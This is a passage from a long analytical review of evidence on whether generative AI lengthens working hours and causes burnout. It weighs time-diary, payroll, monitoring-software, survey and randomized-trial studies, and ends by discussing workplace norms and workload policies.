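However, people in exposed occupations don't necessarily use AI, and the diaries don't show who did. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, cite a survey in which 24% of US workers used generative AI at work by August 2024. Suppose that in 2023 the share of users was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation than in the less exposed one. If only users worked longer, each would have had to add 12.5 hours a week to produce a difference of 3.75 hours. It is hard to believe that the chatbots of 2023 had such a large effect. Employers may have started to expect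 more from everyone in these occupations, or office work may have changed that year for reasons unrelated to AI.

Jiang and colleagues found a smaller difference over the longer period from 2004 to 2023. For this analysis, they measured exposure by having an AI model rate how closely about 9,000 influential AI patents matched each occupation's tasks. The same 50-step difference was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week. This figure fell to 1.15 hours when they looked only at changes within occupations, so about half of it reflects lasting differences between occupations. The patents also cover much older technology, such as handwriting recognition, so the result is only loosely relevant to generative AI.

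Jiang and colleagues left the technology sector out of their main sample because they wanted to study people who use AI rather than those who invent it. This excludes most companies like the one in the Berkeley study. Their data also end in 2023, before people commonly left AI agents to work in the background. Their study supports the idea that AI can lengthen the working week but doesn't directly test the Berkeley account.

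### Why a better tool could lead to longer hours

A tool that saves time on each task might be expected to shorten the week. Jiang and colleagues explain why it might not with a model that the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom published in 1987. An employer can see what a worker produces but not how hard the worker tries, and luck affects the result too. The employer therefore pays a fixed amount plus a share of output:

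pay = fixed amount + s × output

In a textbook version of the model, output is effort times productivity, *p*, plus or minus some luck. Each additional bit of effort is more tiring than the last, so the worker stops at a certain point:

effort = s × p

A larger share encourages more effort, but it also makes pay depend more on luck, and cautious workers want compensation for that. The best share for the employer balances the two:

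s = p² / (p² + R)

*R* is larger when luck matters more or when workers dislike risk more. If *p* and *R* are both 1, the share and effort are both 0.5. If AI raises productivity to 1.2, the share rises to 0.59 and effort rises 42%, to 0.71. The worker tries harder because they get more done each hour and because the employer offers a larger share.

Closer monitoring has a similar effect, because *R* falls if AI helps the employer tell effort from luck. With productivity still at 1, halving *R* raises both the share and effort to 0.67, a third more than before. These numbers are invented, and only the direction of the change matters. Jiang and colleagues measure effort by working hours.

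People who become better off often want more free time, which the simple model leaves out. Jiang and colleagues include this effect through workers' bargaining power. Workers in a strong position can take part of the gain from AI as higher pay and shorter hours. If employers keep the gain, or competition forces them to pass it on to customers through lower prices, little offsets the pressure towards longer hours. The model also allows for AI to shorten hours when it replaces a worker's skills instead of adding to them, because this lowers the return to effort.

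The diaries give some support to each explanation. In the long-run data, hours and hourly pay were both higher in occupations where AI mainly complements people's work. After 2020, when many people began to work from home, hours rose more in occupations where AI is more useful for monitoring, by 2.2 a week for a 50-step difference in rank. Self-employed people, who have no employer to monitor them, showed no such pattern. Where employers struggled to fill vacancies, which strengthens workers' position, the increase in hours associated with AI was 2.9 hours smaller. All these tests share a weakness, which is that they rely on rankings of occupations instead of observations of actual AI use.

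The model only partly fits the Berkeley account. A prompt over lunch achieves more than ten minutes of unaided work would, so working during the break now yields more. Neither researcher has reported that the company tied pay to output, though the hope of a promotion could have a similar effect. But in the model, effort is purely a burden, while people at the company found some of the extra work exciting. If AI makes work more enjoyable, people may work longer even when the reward stays the same.

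### Danish records that show no change

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, avoided the main weakness of the diary study by asking people whether they used AI. In late 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software developers, accountants and teachers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours through December 2024, then compared how hours had changed since ChatGPT's release for chatbot users and similar non-users in the same occupation.

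Recorded hours did not change measurably, even among people who used chatbots every day. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%, or 48 minutes in a 40-hour week. That is hard to reconcile with an increase of several hours, unless the extra time was missing from official records.

A comparison within occupations could miss an increase that affected users and non-users alike, for example if managers raised their expectations of everyone. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore looked at the occupations as a whole. The 11 occupations accounted for about 20% of all hours worked in Denmark both before and after chatbots arrived. If hours in these occupations had risen by 10% while hours elsewhere stayed the same, their share would have grown to about 21.6%. The stable share makes a large general increase in recorded hours unlikely too, unless a fall in employment offset it.

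Danish and American employers may have responded to AI differently, but differences between the countries' labour markets are probably not the whole explanation. Humlum and Vestergaard note that Danish companies can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, and that most of the workers they studied negotiate with their employers every year.

The survey also asked people how they spent the time AI saved them. Among chatbot users, 85% spent it on other tasks, while about 30% spent more time on the task that AI had sped up. Fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Suh and Oh, by contrast, inferred that workers in South Korea had mostly taken the saved time as leisure. People may be reluctant to tell a survey that they rest at work, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

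If people fill the time they save with other tasks, they can produce more without staying later. This may be work intensification, but not necessarily, since someone who completes 12 easier tasks in a day may be no more tired than someone who completes 10 hard ones. The answers show that other tasks took up the saved time, but they don't show how demanding the day became.

AI also created new tasks for about 8% of users at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots and about 17% at workplaces that promoted them. Of these new tasks, 35% involved checking AI output or making sure that AI use followed the rules, and 26% involved fitting AI into existing ways of working.

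AI also created new work for 10% of teachers who didn't use it, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use. Similarly, some engineers in the Berkeley study had to check code that colleagues had written with AI. A study that measures only AI users' time would miss this work.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, argues that AI's early influence is more likely to appear in the mix of tasks within jobs, since there is little sign of an effect on hours or earnings. This agrees with the Danish results and the Berkeley account of task expansion, but not with the idea that AI users generally work longer hours.

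### What ActivTrak measured

ActivTrak's records come from people's computers, so they don't depend on memory or payroll. ActivTrak (2026) published a report in March that compared the activity of 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they began to use AI. Time spent on email rose by 104%, on chat and messaging by 145%, and on business management software by 94%, and no type of activity decreased.

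Following the same people over time avoids comparing busy staff with less busy colleagues. But the report describes no comparison group, so someone who changed jobs, joined a larger project or entered a busy season around the time they tried AI would appear to have become busier because of AI.

The time people spend on email depends on how many messages they deal with as well as how long each one takes. AI could make every message faster to write while people sent three times as many. Fortune's (2026) conclusion that AI had not saved time on any activity therefore doesn't follow from the figures.

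The size of the increases is also hard to believe. According to the report, time in each measured category rose by at least 27%. Yet across all 163,638 employees in the main data, productive time rose by only 5% between 2023 and 2025, while the share of employees using AI grew from 53% to 80%. Their average workday shortened by nine minutes, to 8 hours and 44 minutes. Employees spent an average of 0.8% of their time in AI tools, or about four minutes in an eight-hour day. So little use is unlikely to double anyone's email. Changes in people's jobs, or in how much of their work the software recorded, may explain more of the increase.

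The headlines about 90 extra minutes come from ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), an analysis of 9,140 workers published in late October. Between April and September 2026, the average workday spanned 7.6 hours for non-users and 8.4 to 9.1 hours for AI users, depending on how much they used AI. AI users' workdays were therefore 48 to 90 minutes longer.

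A span includes any time off between the first and last activity, so one evening message can add hours of free time. *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the spans as active workdays, which counts these free hours as work.

ActivTrak also measured work outside scheduled hours. Tech Times UK reports that heavy users, who spent more than 45 minutes a day with AI, did 18 minutes more of this work than non-users. But it made up almost the same share of both groups' workdays, 32.3% for heavy users and 31.9% for non-users, so heavy users don't seem to have moved an unusually large share of their work outside scheduled hours.

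These figures also give a rough estimate of how long heavy users' days were. For non-users, 31.9% of a 7.6-hour span is about 2 hours and 25 minutes. Adding 18 minutes for heavy users gives 2 hours and 43 minutes, which is 32.3% of about 8.4 hours. If ActivTrak calculated both shares from the span, heavy users' days were at the bottom of the range for AI users, and people who used AI less had the longest days. That would be surprising if AI itself were lengthening the day.

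An earlier ActivTrak analysis, *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026), found a similar result among 120,620 people whom the company followed from late 2025 to mid-2026. The deepest AI users had spans of 6 hours and 46 minutes, compared with 7 hours and 5 minutes in the group just below them. Altemus presents this as a sign that deep use of AI saves time. However, the comparison is no better evidence of causation than the October figures, and the group of deepest users contained only 2,369 people, or 2% of the total.

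Both of those spans are also shorter than the 7.6 hours ActivTrak later reported for people who didn't use AI. The company must have studied quite different people or calculated the spans differently, so figures from one publication can't be compared with those from another.

### Why busy people may use AI more

The title of Sugue's (2026) news report, *AI use lengthens workdays by up to 90 minutes, study*, presents the October difference as an effect of AI. But such a gap can appear even if AI has no effect on anyone's hours. For example, a company might have 50 people with 9.5-hour workdays and 50 with 7.5-hour workdays. The busier half has more reason to look for help, so 40 of them start to use AI, compared with 20 of the others. Nobody's hours change, but AI users average about 8.8 hours and non-users 8 hours, a difference of 50 minutes.

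Some evidence suggests that busier people adopt AI more. In the Korean survey, Suh and Oh found that people who worked ten hours more a week were 2.3 percentage points more likely to use it, after adjusting for occupation, industry and other factors. More motivated workers were also more likely to use it. The link with hours is probably too weak to account for the whole gap ActivTrak found. But ActivTrak does not appear to have adjusted for occupation, so its non-users may also include more part-time staff and more people who do much of their work away from a computer.

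ActivTrak grouped people by how many minutes a day they used AI, which may add to the problem. Someone who is at the computer for longer has more time to use AI, so a long day can move them into a higher group.

Altemus reports that AI users' lead in productive time stayed at about 17 minutes a day over three quarters. This steady gap is consistent with AI users having been busier from the start, or with an effect that appeared quickly and then stopped growing. It fits less well with a workload that keeps creeping up.

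### One working day, measured four ways

The example of an invented engineer who prompts AI at lunch and once in the evening shows how much the measures of working hours can differ. With AI, the engineer works 45 minutes more a day, nearly all of it during what used to be breaks. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that the contract covers the office day minus lunch, and that the engineer tells a diary interviewer about lunch but not about shorter interruptions to work or rest.

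| Measure | Before AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time actually spent working | 7 h 15 min | 8 h | +45 min |
| Contracted hours | 7 h 45 min | 7 h 45 min | None |
| Time diary in 15-minute steps | 7 h 45 min | 7 h 45 min | None |
| Workday span | 8 h 30 min | 12 h 5 min | +3 h 35 min |

Contracted hours and the time diary don't show the increase, and the span from first to last activity overstates it almost fivefold. A count of activity outside usual hours, like the one He and colleagues used, would include the evening prompt but not the free time before it. It would still leave out work done during breaks.

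Official records for salaried staff probably reflect paid hours more closely than time actually worked, so the Danish result and the Berkeley account can both be true. An extra 45 minutes a day is 3.75 hours a week, far more than the Danish estimates allow, but employers have no reason to record extra work time that comes from, for example, a shorter lunch. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that people absorb much of the change through adjustments that conventional statistics don't capture.

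Both findings can be true, but that is not evidence that unrecorded work has grown in Denmark. People there could equally be doing different tasks in the same time and with the same breaks. The Danish study gives good reason to doubt that AI has added much to paid hours, but it does not show whether people now work during their breaks.

The American diaries easily miss short prompts, yet they show a large increase in working time. If AI caused the increase, people must have been working in blocks long enough to remember the next day, such as an extra half-hour at the end of the afternoon. Ranganathan and Ye describe brief prompts instead, so the diary study can't confirm their account of how work entered breaks.

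### Randomized trials and the test that is still missing

Randomized trials avoid the bias that can arise when workers choose for themselves whether to use AI. Dillon and colleagues ran the largest relevant trial, with 7,137 office workers at 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. In the second half of the six-month trial, those who used Copilot spent two fewer hours on email each week and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers detected no change in the number or mix of tasks.

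This experiment is the best evidence so far on what AI does to after-hours work, and it suggests the opposite of what the Berkeley study found. Microsoft sells Copilot and employs three of the four researchers, but the random assignment makes the result much harder to dismiss than a company survey. The study measured activity only in Microsoft's products, so it would miss an evening prompt to another company's chatbot. The tool could draft and summarise text, but workers couldn't leave it to work on a programming task for an hour.

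The trial was also poorly suited to detecting the cycle Ye describes, in which colleagues get used to higher output. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, and companies could buy no more than 300 licences each. One person producing more is unlikely to change what a whole team expects. Results were similar for people who had more colleagues with the tool, which is evidence against expectations rising quickly, but almost nobody worked in a company where everyone had it.

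*Dear Diary* (2024) describes a three-week trial that measured software engineers' working days through daily diaries and computer records. At a large company, one group received GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, another went without AI coding tools, and a third continued using Copilot as before. The computer records included hours spent coding and also covered the six weeks before the trial. The diaries and records can be used to fill gaps in each other, but three weeks is too short for small additions to the workload to become normal.

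A trial could settle the matter by giving AI agents to randomly chosen teams, or preferably whole companies, and making the others wait a year. Engineers who review the extra code should be in the same group as the people who produce it, so that the results include both the time AI saves and the time it adds. Measurement would have to start some months before anyone gets the tools.

The trial would also need a better measure of work than contracted hours or the span of the workday. Researchers could message people at random moments, including lunch and evenings, and ask whether they are working. For the invented engineer, an extra 45 minutes would raise the share of working moments in a 16-hour waking day by almost five percentage points. Researchers could probably detect a change of that size by messaging a few hundred people in each group over several weeks. If they instead used single-day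 diaries as variable as the American ones, they would need about 1,000 people per group to detect a difference of 3.75 hours a week and about 14,500 to detect a difference of one hour. Allowing for the similarity of people on the same team would raise those numbers.

If the teams with AI gradually began to work at more of these moments than the teams still waiting for it, AI would be lengthening their working time. If total working time stayed level but people did more tasks at once, they would be fitting more work into the same hours. If neither changed over a full year, the pattern Ranganathan and Ye found would probably depend on something particular to the company they studied.

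## Whether the extra work causes strain and burnout

People at the company in the Berkeley study said they felt momentum while prompting, but some felt stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. Ye told Counts that more intense work can feel positive in short bursts during the day, but that the cumulative effect creates strain.

The more serious consequences are predictions. Ye expects constant switching and reduced recovery to impair people's judgment over time and lead to more errors. In their article, Ranganathan and Ye also warn of burnout, lower-quality work and staff turnover. But Rogelberg (2026) writes in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* that the heavier workload "subsequently led to more burnout", and ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* also presents burnout as a finding of the study. Neither Ye's interview nor the press coverage mentions a burnout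 questionnaire, a count of errors or a record of who quit.

Ye's explanation is plausible, but the interviews may have produced some of the contrast. Many people with busy jobs would say they feel stretched if asked to reflect on their work as a whole, and nobody seems to have asked these employees the same question before AI arrived. The contrast is a good reason to look for strain, but it doesn't show how much of the strain came from AI.

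### Burnout and the balance of demands and resources

Burnout includes exhaustion, detachment (which often shows as cynicism), and a weaker sense of being good at one's job. The Maslach Burnout Inventory, a standard questionnaire, measures the three separately.

By this definition, the workers interviewed in the Berkeley study describe at most the beginning of burnout. Feeling stretched and unable to switch off may lead to exhaustion, but people who talk about momentum and new abilities don't sound cynical or doubtful about their competence. The prediction would fully come true only if their enthusiasm also faded.

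Researchers often explain burnout with the job demands-resources model, which Evangelia Demerouti and colleagues published in 2001. Demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort and wear people out, such as a heavy workload or pressure from managers. Resources, such as autonomy, support and training, help people reach their goals, cope with the demands or grow. Burnout becomes likely when demands are high and resources are low, so two people with the same workload can fare differently.

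AI can add to both sides, as the changes at the Berkeley company show.

| Change | Added demands | Added resources |
|---|---|---|
| Product managers write code | Engineers have more code to review and more colleagues to coach | Product managers learn a skill and no longer have to wait for an engineer |
| Work enters breaks and evenings | People have less time to recover | People have more freedom to choose when they work |
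| Several tasks run at once | People have more results to check and more to keep in mind | People finally finish tasks they had put off |

When product managers write code, they get most of the benefit, while engineers carry most of the burden. Average burnout at the company could therefore stay the same while engineers became more exhausted and product managers less exhausted.

### A test of the model among developers

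Feng, Afroz and Sarma (2026), in *From Gains to Strains*, applied the model to AI in a 2025 survey of 442 developers, recruited mainly through open-source communities. Participants rated statements on five-point scales. The measure of demands combined workload ("My job requires me to work harder") with pressure from employers and colleagues to use AI. The measure of resources combined developers' control over their work with time and training to learn AI. Four statements about burnout covered exhaustion, loss of interest, job insecurity and whether the workload was manageable.

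The researchers also took into account whether people felt positive about AI. With everything measured in standard deviations, they found approximately this relationship:

burnout = 0.40 × demands − 0.36 × resources − 0.25 × positive view of AI + an unexplained remainder

An otherwise typical developer whose demands are one standard deviation above average would have a burnout score 0.40 standard deviations above average, higher than about 65% of developers. If their resources are also one standard deviation above average, the predicted score falls almost back to the average. The three factors together account for about 40% of the differences in burnout between developers.

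Workload contributed more than pressure to use AI to the measure of demands, and autonomy contributed more than training to the measure of resources. Developers at larger companies reported more pressure and less autonomy, but also better access to training. Burnout did not differ measurably with company size, experience or whether someone mainly wrote code.

Some of the developers' comments resemble what Ye heard. One wrote of moving "mountains of work" with AI while losing their passion for it. Another conveyed how a pace can feel easy and still be too fast to keep up, comparing their brain to a car that runs best at 65 miles an hour but is doing a seemingly effortless 100 with a new fuel additive.

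The survey is better evidence for the model than for any claim about AI. Feng and colleagues conclude that adopting AI heightens burnout by increasing job demands, but their analysis starts with those demands and doesn't test whether AI use increases them. A developer whose employer had just halved the team would report a heavy workload and more burnout with or without AI.

Some of the link between demands and burnout may also come from the wording of the questions. Someone who agrees with "I often have to do more work than I can do well", which counts towards demands, will probably also say that their workload is unmanageable, which counts towards burnout. The researchers' statistical checks suggested that the two scales measure different things, but this overlap could still make the link look stronger than it is.

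### What the "brain fry" survey measured

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues at BCG and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies and asked them directly whether AI had exhausted them. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, which they published in March 2026, defines the term as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it at some point.

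Participants described a "buzzing" feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches. One finance director had gone back and forth with AI for so long that they could no longer tell whether the result made sense and had to leave it until the next day.

The 14% is hard to interpret. People could answer yes after a single bad afternoon, so the figure doesn't show how many have the problem regularly. The question also named AI as the cause, so people had to judge whether AI or something else, such as a deadline, had tired them. It would help to know how many would say the same about email or meetings.

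ITPro reports rates of 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers and leaders. Each group must be fairly small in a survey of this size, so the exact figures are uncertain.

People who reported brain fry scored 33% higher on decision fatigue, 11% higher on minor errors and 39% higher on major errors, according to Search Engine Journal's *Marketers report highest rates of AI brain fry, report finds*. The error figures are self-reported, and exhausted people may judge themselves more harshly as well as make more mistakes, so the actual increase in major errors may not be 39%. Among those with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their job, compared with 25% of the others.

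People who had to oversee AI closely reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those who did little overseeing. Brain fry was also more common among people who felt that AI had increased their workload. Bedard and colleagues argue that oversight and extra work together "increase an employee’s sphere of accountability", because people have to watch more tools and answer for more results in the same time. Ye observed something similar among people who ran several agents at once.

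People felt more productive with a second AI tool and slightly more so with a third, but less productive with a fourth. Rogelberg cites Francesco Bonacci, a software engineer and founder of Cua AI, who described ending up with many half-finished projects. Bonacci blamed the temptation to use every new capability, which fragmented attention until less work got finished.

By contrast, people who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower, though they were no less mentally tired. The researchers explain that burnout questionnaires mostly measure emotional and physical distress, while mental fatigue comes from overloading attention and working memory. Someone who hands their expense reports to AI may like their job better but use the time saved for work that takes more concentration. The Berkeley prediction could therefore hold for mental fatigue but not for burnout,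 at least where AI mainly takes over dull work.

### Tiring tools or tired users

BCG's summary states only that the use of AI tools "may be causing the mental exhaustion". This caution is justified because a single survey can't show whether AI use or exhaustion came first. People who are already tired may turn to AI to get through the day. As with working hours, busy people may also be more likely to use AI. Julie Bedard, the study's lead author, told Axios that the researchers had seen the problem in people "perceived as really high performers", who probably had a lot to do before AI arrived.

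Self-reports are also hard to interpret because someone having a bad month may give gloomier answers to every question, including those about workload, mistakes and plans to quit. Surveys can then show links between these problems even if none of them causes the others.

AI might also cause distress without adding any work. *The impact of generative AI use on employees' psychological distress* (Liu, Li and Li, 2026) linked AI use to distress through job insecurity and loneliness at work, based on a survey of 424 Chinese employees. People may fear that AI will replace them, or miss the conversations they used to have with colleagues. If these are the main reasons for their distress, a lighter workload would not help much. The study shares the others' weakness of relying on a single survey, but it offers a serious alternative to the Berkeley explanation.

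### Studies that follow the same workers

Researchers can deal with some of these problems by questioning the same people repeatedly and comparing each person's burnout at times of heavy and light AI use.

The largest study, *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), uses a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 US workers from 2023 to early 2026. Participants rated how often they felt burnt out at work, from never to always. The table shows how much higher these ratings were with AI use at least a few times a week than with use once a year or less. The figures are for workers whose employer had not communicated a clear plan for AI.

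| Comparison | Difference in burnout, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Different people | 0.115 |
| The same person at different times | 0.047 |
| The same person, allowing for trends in each occupation | 0.027 |
| The same person around a change of employer | 0.272 |

About 60% of the difference between people disappears when Makridis compares each person with themselves, so much of it seems to reflect who uses AI rather than AI's effect on them. Neither the second nor the third figure is clearly different from zero by the usual standard, and even the upper ends of their plausible ranges are only about 0.1 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move a typical worker from the 50th to the 54th percentile of burnout.

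The figure for people who changed employers is much larger, but it comes from far fewer answers and could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.5. These people also got new managers, colleagues and tasks, any of which could be exhausting, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

Savolainen, Osma and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison contributes to work exhaustion*, found no link either, using the exhaustion questions from the Maslach inventory. They surveyed 2,109 Finnish workers in autumn 2024 and contacted them again in spring and autumn 2025. People who used AI daily were no more exhausted than those who used it less, and individuals did not become measurably more exhausted when they started using it daily. Average exhaustion barely changed, from 14.9 to 14.5 on a 30-point scale.

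However, fewer than 300 people in each round said they used AI daily, and the people who dropped out had been somewhat more exhausted at the start. Frequency of use also doesn't distinguish someone who translates a few emails a day from someone who supervises three agents, which matters because the BCG survey linked strain to particular uses of AI. When Finnish workers used more kinds of AI tool, their exhaustion rose by 0.02 standard deviations, a tiny change that narrowly missed statistical significance.

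In a further analysis, Savolainen and colleagues found that heavier AI use went with slightly more exhaustion among people who compare themselves with others more than average. That fits the idea that visible output raises expectations, but they had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result may be a coincidence.

Wang and Li (2026), in *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout*, surveyed 313 employees in China twice, a month apart. Among people who started with similar burnout, higher AI use in the first survey predicted more burnout in the second, but it explained only about 1% more of the differences in later burnout. People with more burnout also used more AI a month later, as one would expect if tired workers turn to AI for help, but this result did not hold up in an alternative calculation.

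Wang and Li's detailed results fit the Berkeley account poorly. AI use most strongly predicted a weaker sense of competence. It predicted cynicism less strongly, and its link with exhaustion could be due to chance. Ye heard from people who felt more capable but also more stretched. One possible reason for the difference is that Wang and Li asked whether people used AI for most of their job, so their heaviest users may have been people whose work AI was taking over rather than people using it to take on more. A month may also be too short for exhaustion to build up.

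Randomized trials provide better evidence on causes, but they test quite different uses of AI. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* (Fang, Han and Ma, 2026) reviewed 43 studies and found only three such trials, all in healthcare. Two tested AI scribes, which write up a clinician's notes from the conversation with a patient. In one, with 66 practitioners, scores for exhaustion and detachment fell by 0.44 points. The other tested two scribes, and burnout fell from its starting level with both. In the third trial, a programme that AI tailored to individual nurses also reduced burnout.

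These results are evidence against the idea that AI generally burns people out. But a scribe removes paperwork, and a clinic's appointment book limits how much new work can replace it, a limit software teams rarely have. The review also includes a survey of 6,726 Chinese radiologists in which those who used AI had 20% higher odds of burnout, though the survey can't show whether the AI use or the burnout came first.

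### What would confirm or refute the prediction

Guizani and Subasinghage (2026) point out in *At What Cost?* that researchers know little about how AI affects the well-being of developers, who are among its heaviest users. Fang and colleagues call for studies that measure people's burnout before they get AI, while they adjust to it and after long use. They suggest that strain may rise at first and then fall as people master the tools and get support. Ranganathan and Ye expect strain to accumulate as extra work becomes normal. Strain rises in the first months under both accounts, so a study would have to run for at least a year or two to tell them apart.

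If Ranganathan and Ye are right, people's workloads should grow before their exhaustion does, and exhaustion should rise most among those who took on the most work. It should rise less among people who use AI just as heavily but whose workload stayed the same. If those users became just as exhausted, job insecurity or loneliness would be a more likely cause. If workloads grew but exhaustion returned to its earlier level within two years, the prediction of burnout would be wrong, even if people still said they were busy.

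Researchers would also need records of errors and departures, since people's accounts of their mistakes and plans to quit are weak substitutes. Ranganathan and Ye could start by finding out which of their interviewees have left the company since the fieldwork ended a year ago. The small number of interviewees would be a problem, though. If five of 20 people who had felt stretched had left, compared with two of 20 who had not felt stretched, the difference could easily be due to chance.

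## What employers and workers can do about it

Ranganathan and Ye recommend that companies develop an "AI practice", their name for shared norms on when to use AI, when to stop and how far work should grow. Ye described three parts to Counts:

- Intentional pauses are short, structured moments before a major decision, in which someone raises a counterargument or explains how the choice serves the organisation's goals.
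- Sequencing means that a team deals with non-urgent updates in batches and protects periods in which people can concentrate.
- Human grounding sets time aside for check-ins and conversation, so that people don't work only with their tools.

For example, a team about to promise a customer a new feature might first spend five minutes considering the best argument against it. An engineer running three AI agents might check their results at 11 a.m. and 3 p.m. instead of each time one finishes.

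### Which mechanisms the practice would check

Sequencing suits parallel work because much of the strain comes from agents that finish or get stuck at unpredictable times. A worker who reads results only twice a day, for example at eleven and three, switches tasks less often. But an agent that needs input at 11:05 then sits idle until three, which may bother people who started it to save time.

Sequencing does less about blurred boundaries, because focus windows prevent interruptions during work but don't stop people from working during lunch. Ranganathan and Ye also suggest holding updates until natural breakpoints. A team that treated lunch as a breakpoint could have a batch of AI output to read at noon. It would need another rule, such as reading the batch at 11:30 and starting nothing new before lunch.

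Intentional pauses come before major decisions, so they would probably miss most task expansion. A product manager who is "just trying things" doesn't seem to be making a major decision, and by the time an engineer hears about the product manager's code, it is already waiting for review. Human grounding could help more, since a colleague might talk someone out of a poor idea. But the conversation has to happen before the person prompts the AI, and it also takes the engineer's time.

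It is unclear how much AI separates colleagues. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), 248 US knowledge workers who regularly used AI judged descriptions of situations at work, and using AI lowered their intention to ask colleagues for help. People may act differently in practice than they intend to in an imagined situation. Tilo (2026), in *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds*, reports a survey of more than 6,000 knowledge workers that points the other way. Among frequent AI users, 64% said they worked with colleagues more than they had a year earlier, compared with 25% of those who used AI less. Jabra, which ran the survey, sells headsets and meeting-room equipment and benefits from the idea that work is becoming more collaborative.

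Both results could be true if people ask for less advice but spend more time coordinating. In that case, a conversation about what is worth building would help more than another status meeting.

None of the three parts gives engineers more time for reviews or changes what managers expect. The definition of an AI practice allows for this, since norms on how far work should grow could limit people's roles or output. But Ye's examples don't include such a limit.

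### Why pauses may not hold

If targets, staffing and pay drive the extra work, better habits won't reduce it. With twelve tasks and 40 minutes of checking on each, the hypothetical analyst works 44 hours a week. Adding 15 minutes of pauses a day would bring that to 45 hours and 15 minutes, so the analyst will probably drop the pauses in the first busy week or make up the time in the evening. If the norm were ten tasks, the analyst could take the same pauses and work just under 38 hours a week.

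Staffing and pay can also undermine the practice. An engineer can't protect a focus window for long if three colleagues are waiting and nobody else can review their code. Someone whose promotion depends on visible output hurts their chances by stopping early, whatever the team has agreed about breaks. A daily check-in also doesn't give workers bargaining power, which Jiang and colleagues say workers need to keep a share of the gains from AI.

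Neither researcher seems to have answered this objection publicly, but their findings suggest a likely reply. People at the company often took on extra work without being asked, so lower targets alone might not have stopped them. For example, someone excited about an idea would still send a prompt at nine in the evening.

Ranganathan and Ye could add that pauses can save time. The analyst's pauses take three and three-quarter hours over three weeks, about as long as one task. If they lead the analyst to drop one pointless task in that time, they save about as much time as they take. But this works only if the analyst doesn't have to replace the dropped task with another. The reply is therefore convincing while extra work is voluntary, but much less so once it becomes the norm.

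A company could test the disagreement by randomly assigning teams to adopt the pauses, a lower target, both or neither. If the pauses reduced workload only on teams that also had a lower target, the critics would be right.

### Changing the workload itself

Employers could start by counting review and coaching as work. The hypothetical date-filter request took an engineer 2.75 hours. Fourteen requests like it each week would take 38.5 hours, nearly all of one engineer's time. A manager who could see that total would have a reason to hire another engineer or accept fewer requests.

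Counting might also help distribute work more fairly. AI's "invisible work" falls disproportionately on middle managers and women, according to Husler's article on University of Notre Dame research, *'Invisible work' of AI falls disproportionately to middle managers, women*. The research drew on two workshops in July 2026, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is. But if the number of reviews becomes a target, people can meet it by approving code they haven't read.

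Teams can also agree on who may take on which tasks. Product managers might be free to change text and layout, while anything that touches customer data goes to an engineer as a ticket. Under that rule, the date filter would have gone to an engineer before anyone wrote it. The rule would also take away some of what people enjoyed about their wider jobs, so it makes sense to restrict only tasks where other people have to deal with the mistakes. Teams can make roles clearer and still benefit from AI. People at the companies in the Anthropic interviews said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it.

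Resetting targets openly would mean deciding in advance how to use the time AI saves. When checking takes 20 minutes per task, the analyst saves six hours and 40 minutes on the original ten tasks. The team could use half of that time for an eleventh task and keep the rest for learning and slack. Workers might still think the new target was too high, but they could dispute a number their manager had announced more easily than an unstated expectation.

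Employers also influence expectations through what they praise. In an interview for UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* (2026), Gabriella Kellerman, a researcher on the BCG survey of brain fry, advises employers not to reward the quantity of AI use. Brain fry was less common where organisations stressed work-life balance and where teams used AI together. Kellerman calls the message about balance "highly protective", but organisations that send it may also give people less work, which could explain the lower rate of brain fry.

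Workers who can't safely refuse extra tasks on their own may be able to bargain together over how to share the gains. They could ask for higher pay, more reviewers or shorter hours. Higher pay compensates people for a heavier workload but doesn't reduce it, so the other two are better options for anyone worried about strain.

### Evidence from focus time, disconnection rules and shorter weeks

Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI practice, or any of these alternatives, reduces workload that AI created. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a field experiment on rules for working with AI, but it examines how people can use the tools more effectively, not whether they end up with too much to do. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) points out that such experiments are rare because they are expensive and mostly large, wealthy firms are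 willing to run them. It proposes trying out AI rollouts on simulated employees first. That could narrow the options, but a simulation can't establish how real colleagues will react when someone stops answering messages in the evening.

The closest evidence on sequencing comes from software that reserves time for focused work in people's calendars. *Focused Time Saves Nine* (Das Swain, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) tested it in a randomized trial with 89 workers who had never used it. Those who received it reported better performance and deeper immersion in their work, while their overall work activity fell. This is encouraging because the protected time didn't fill up with more activity.

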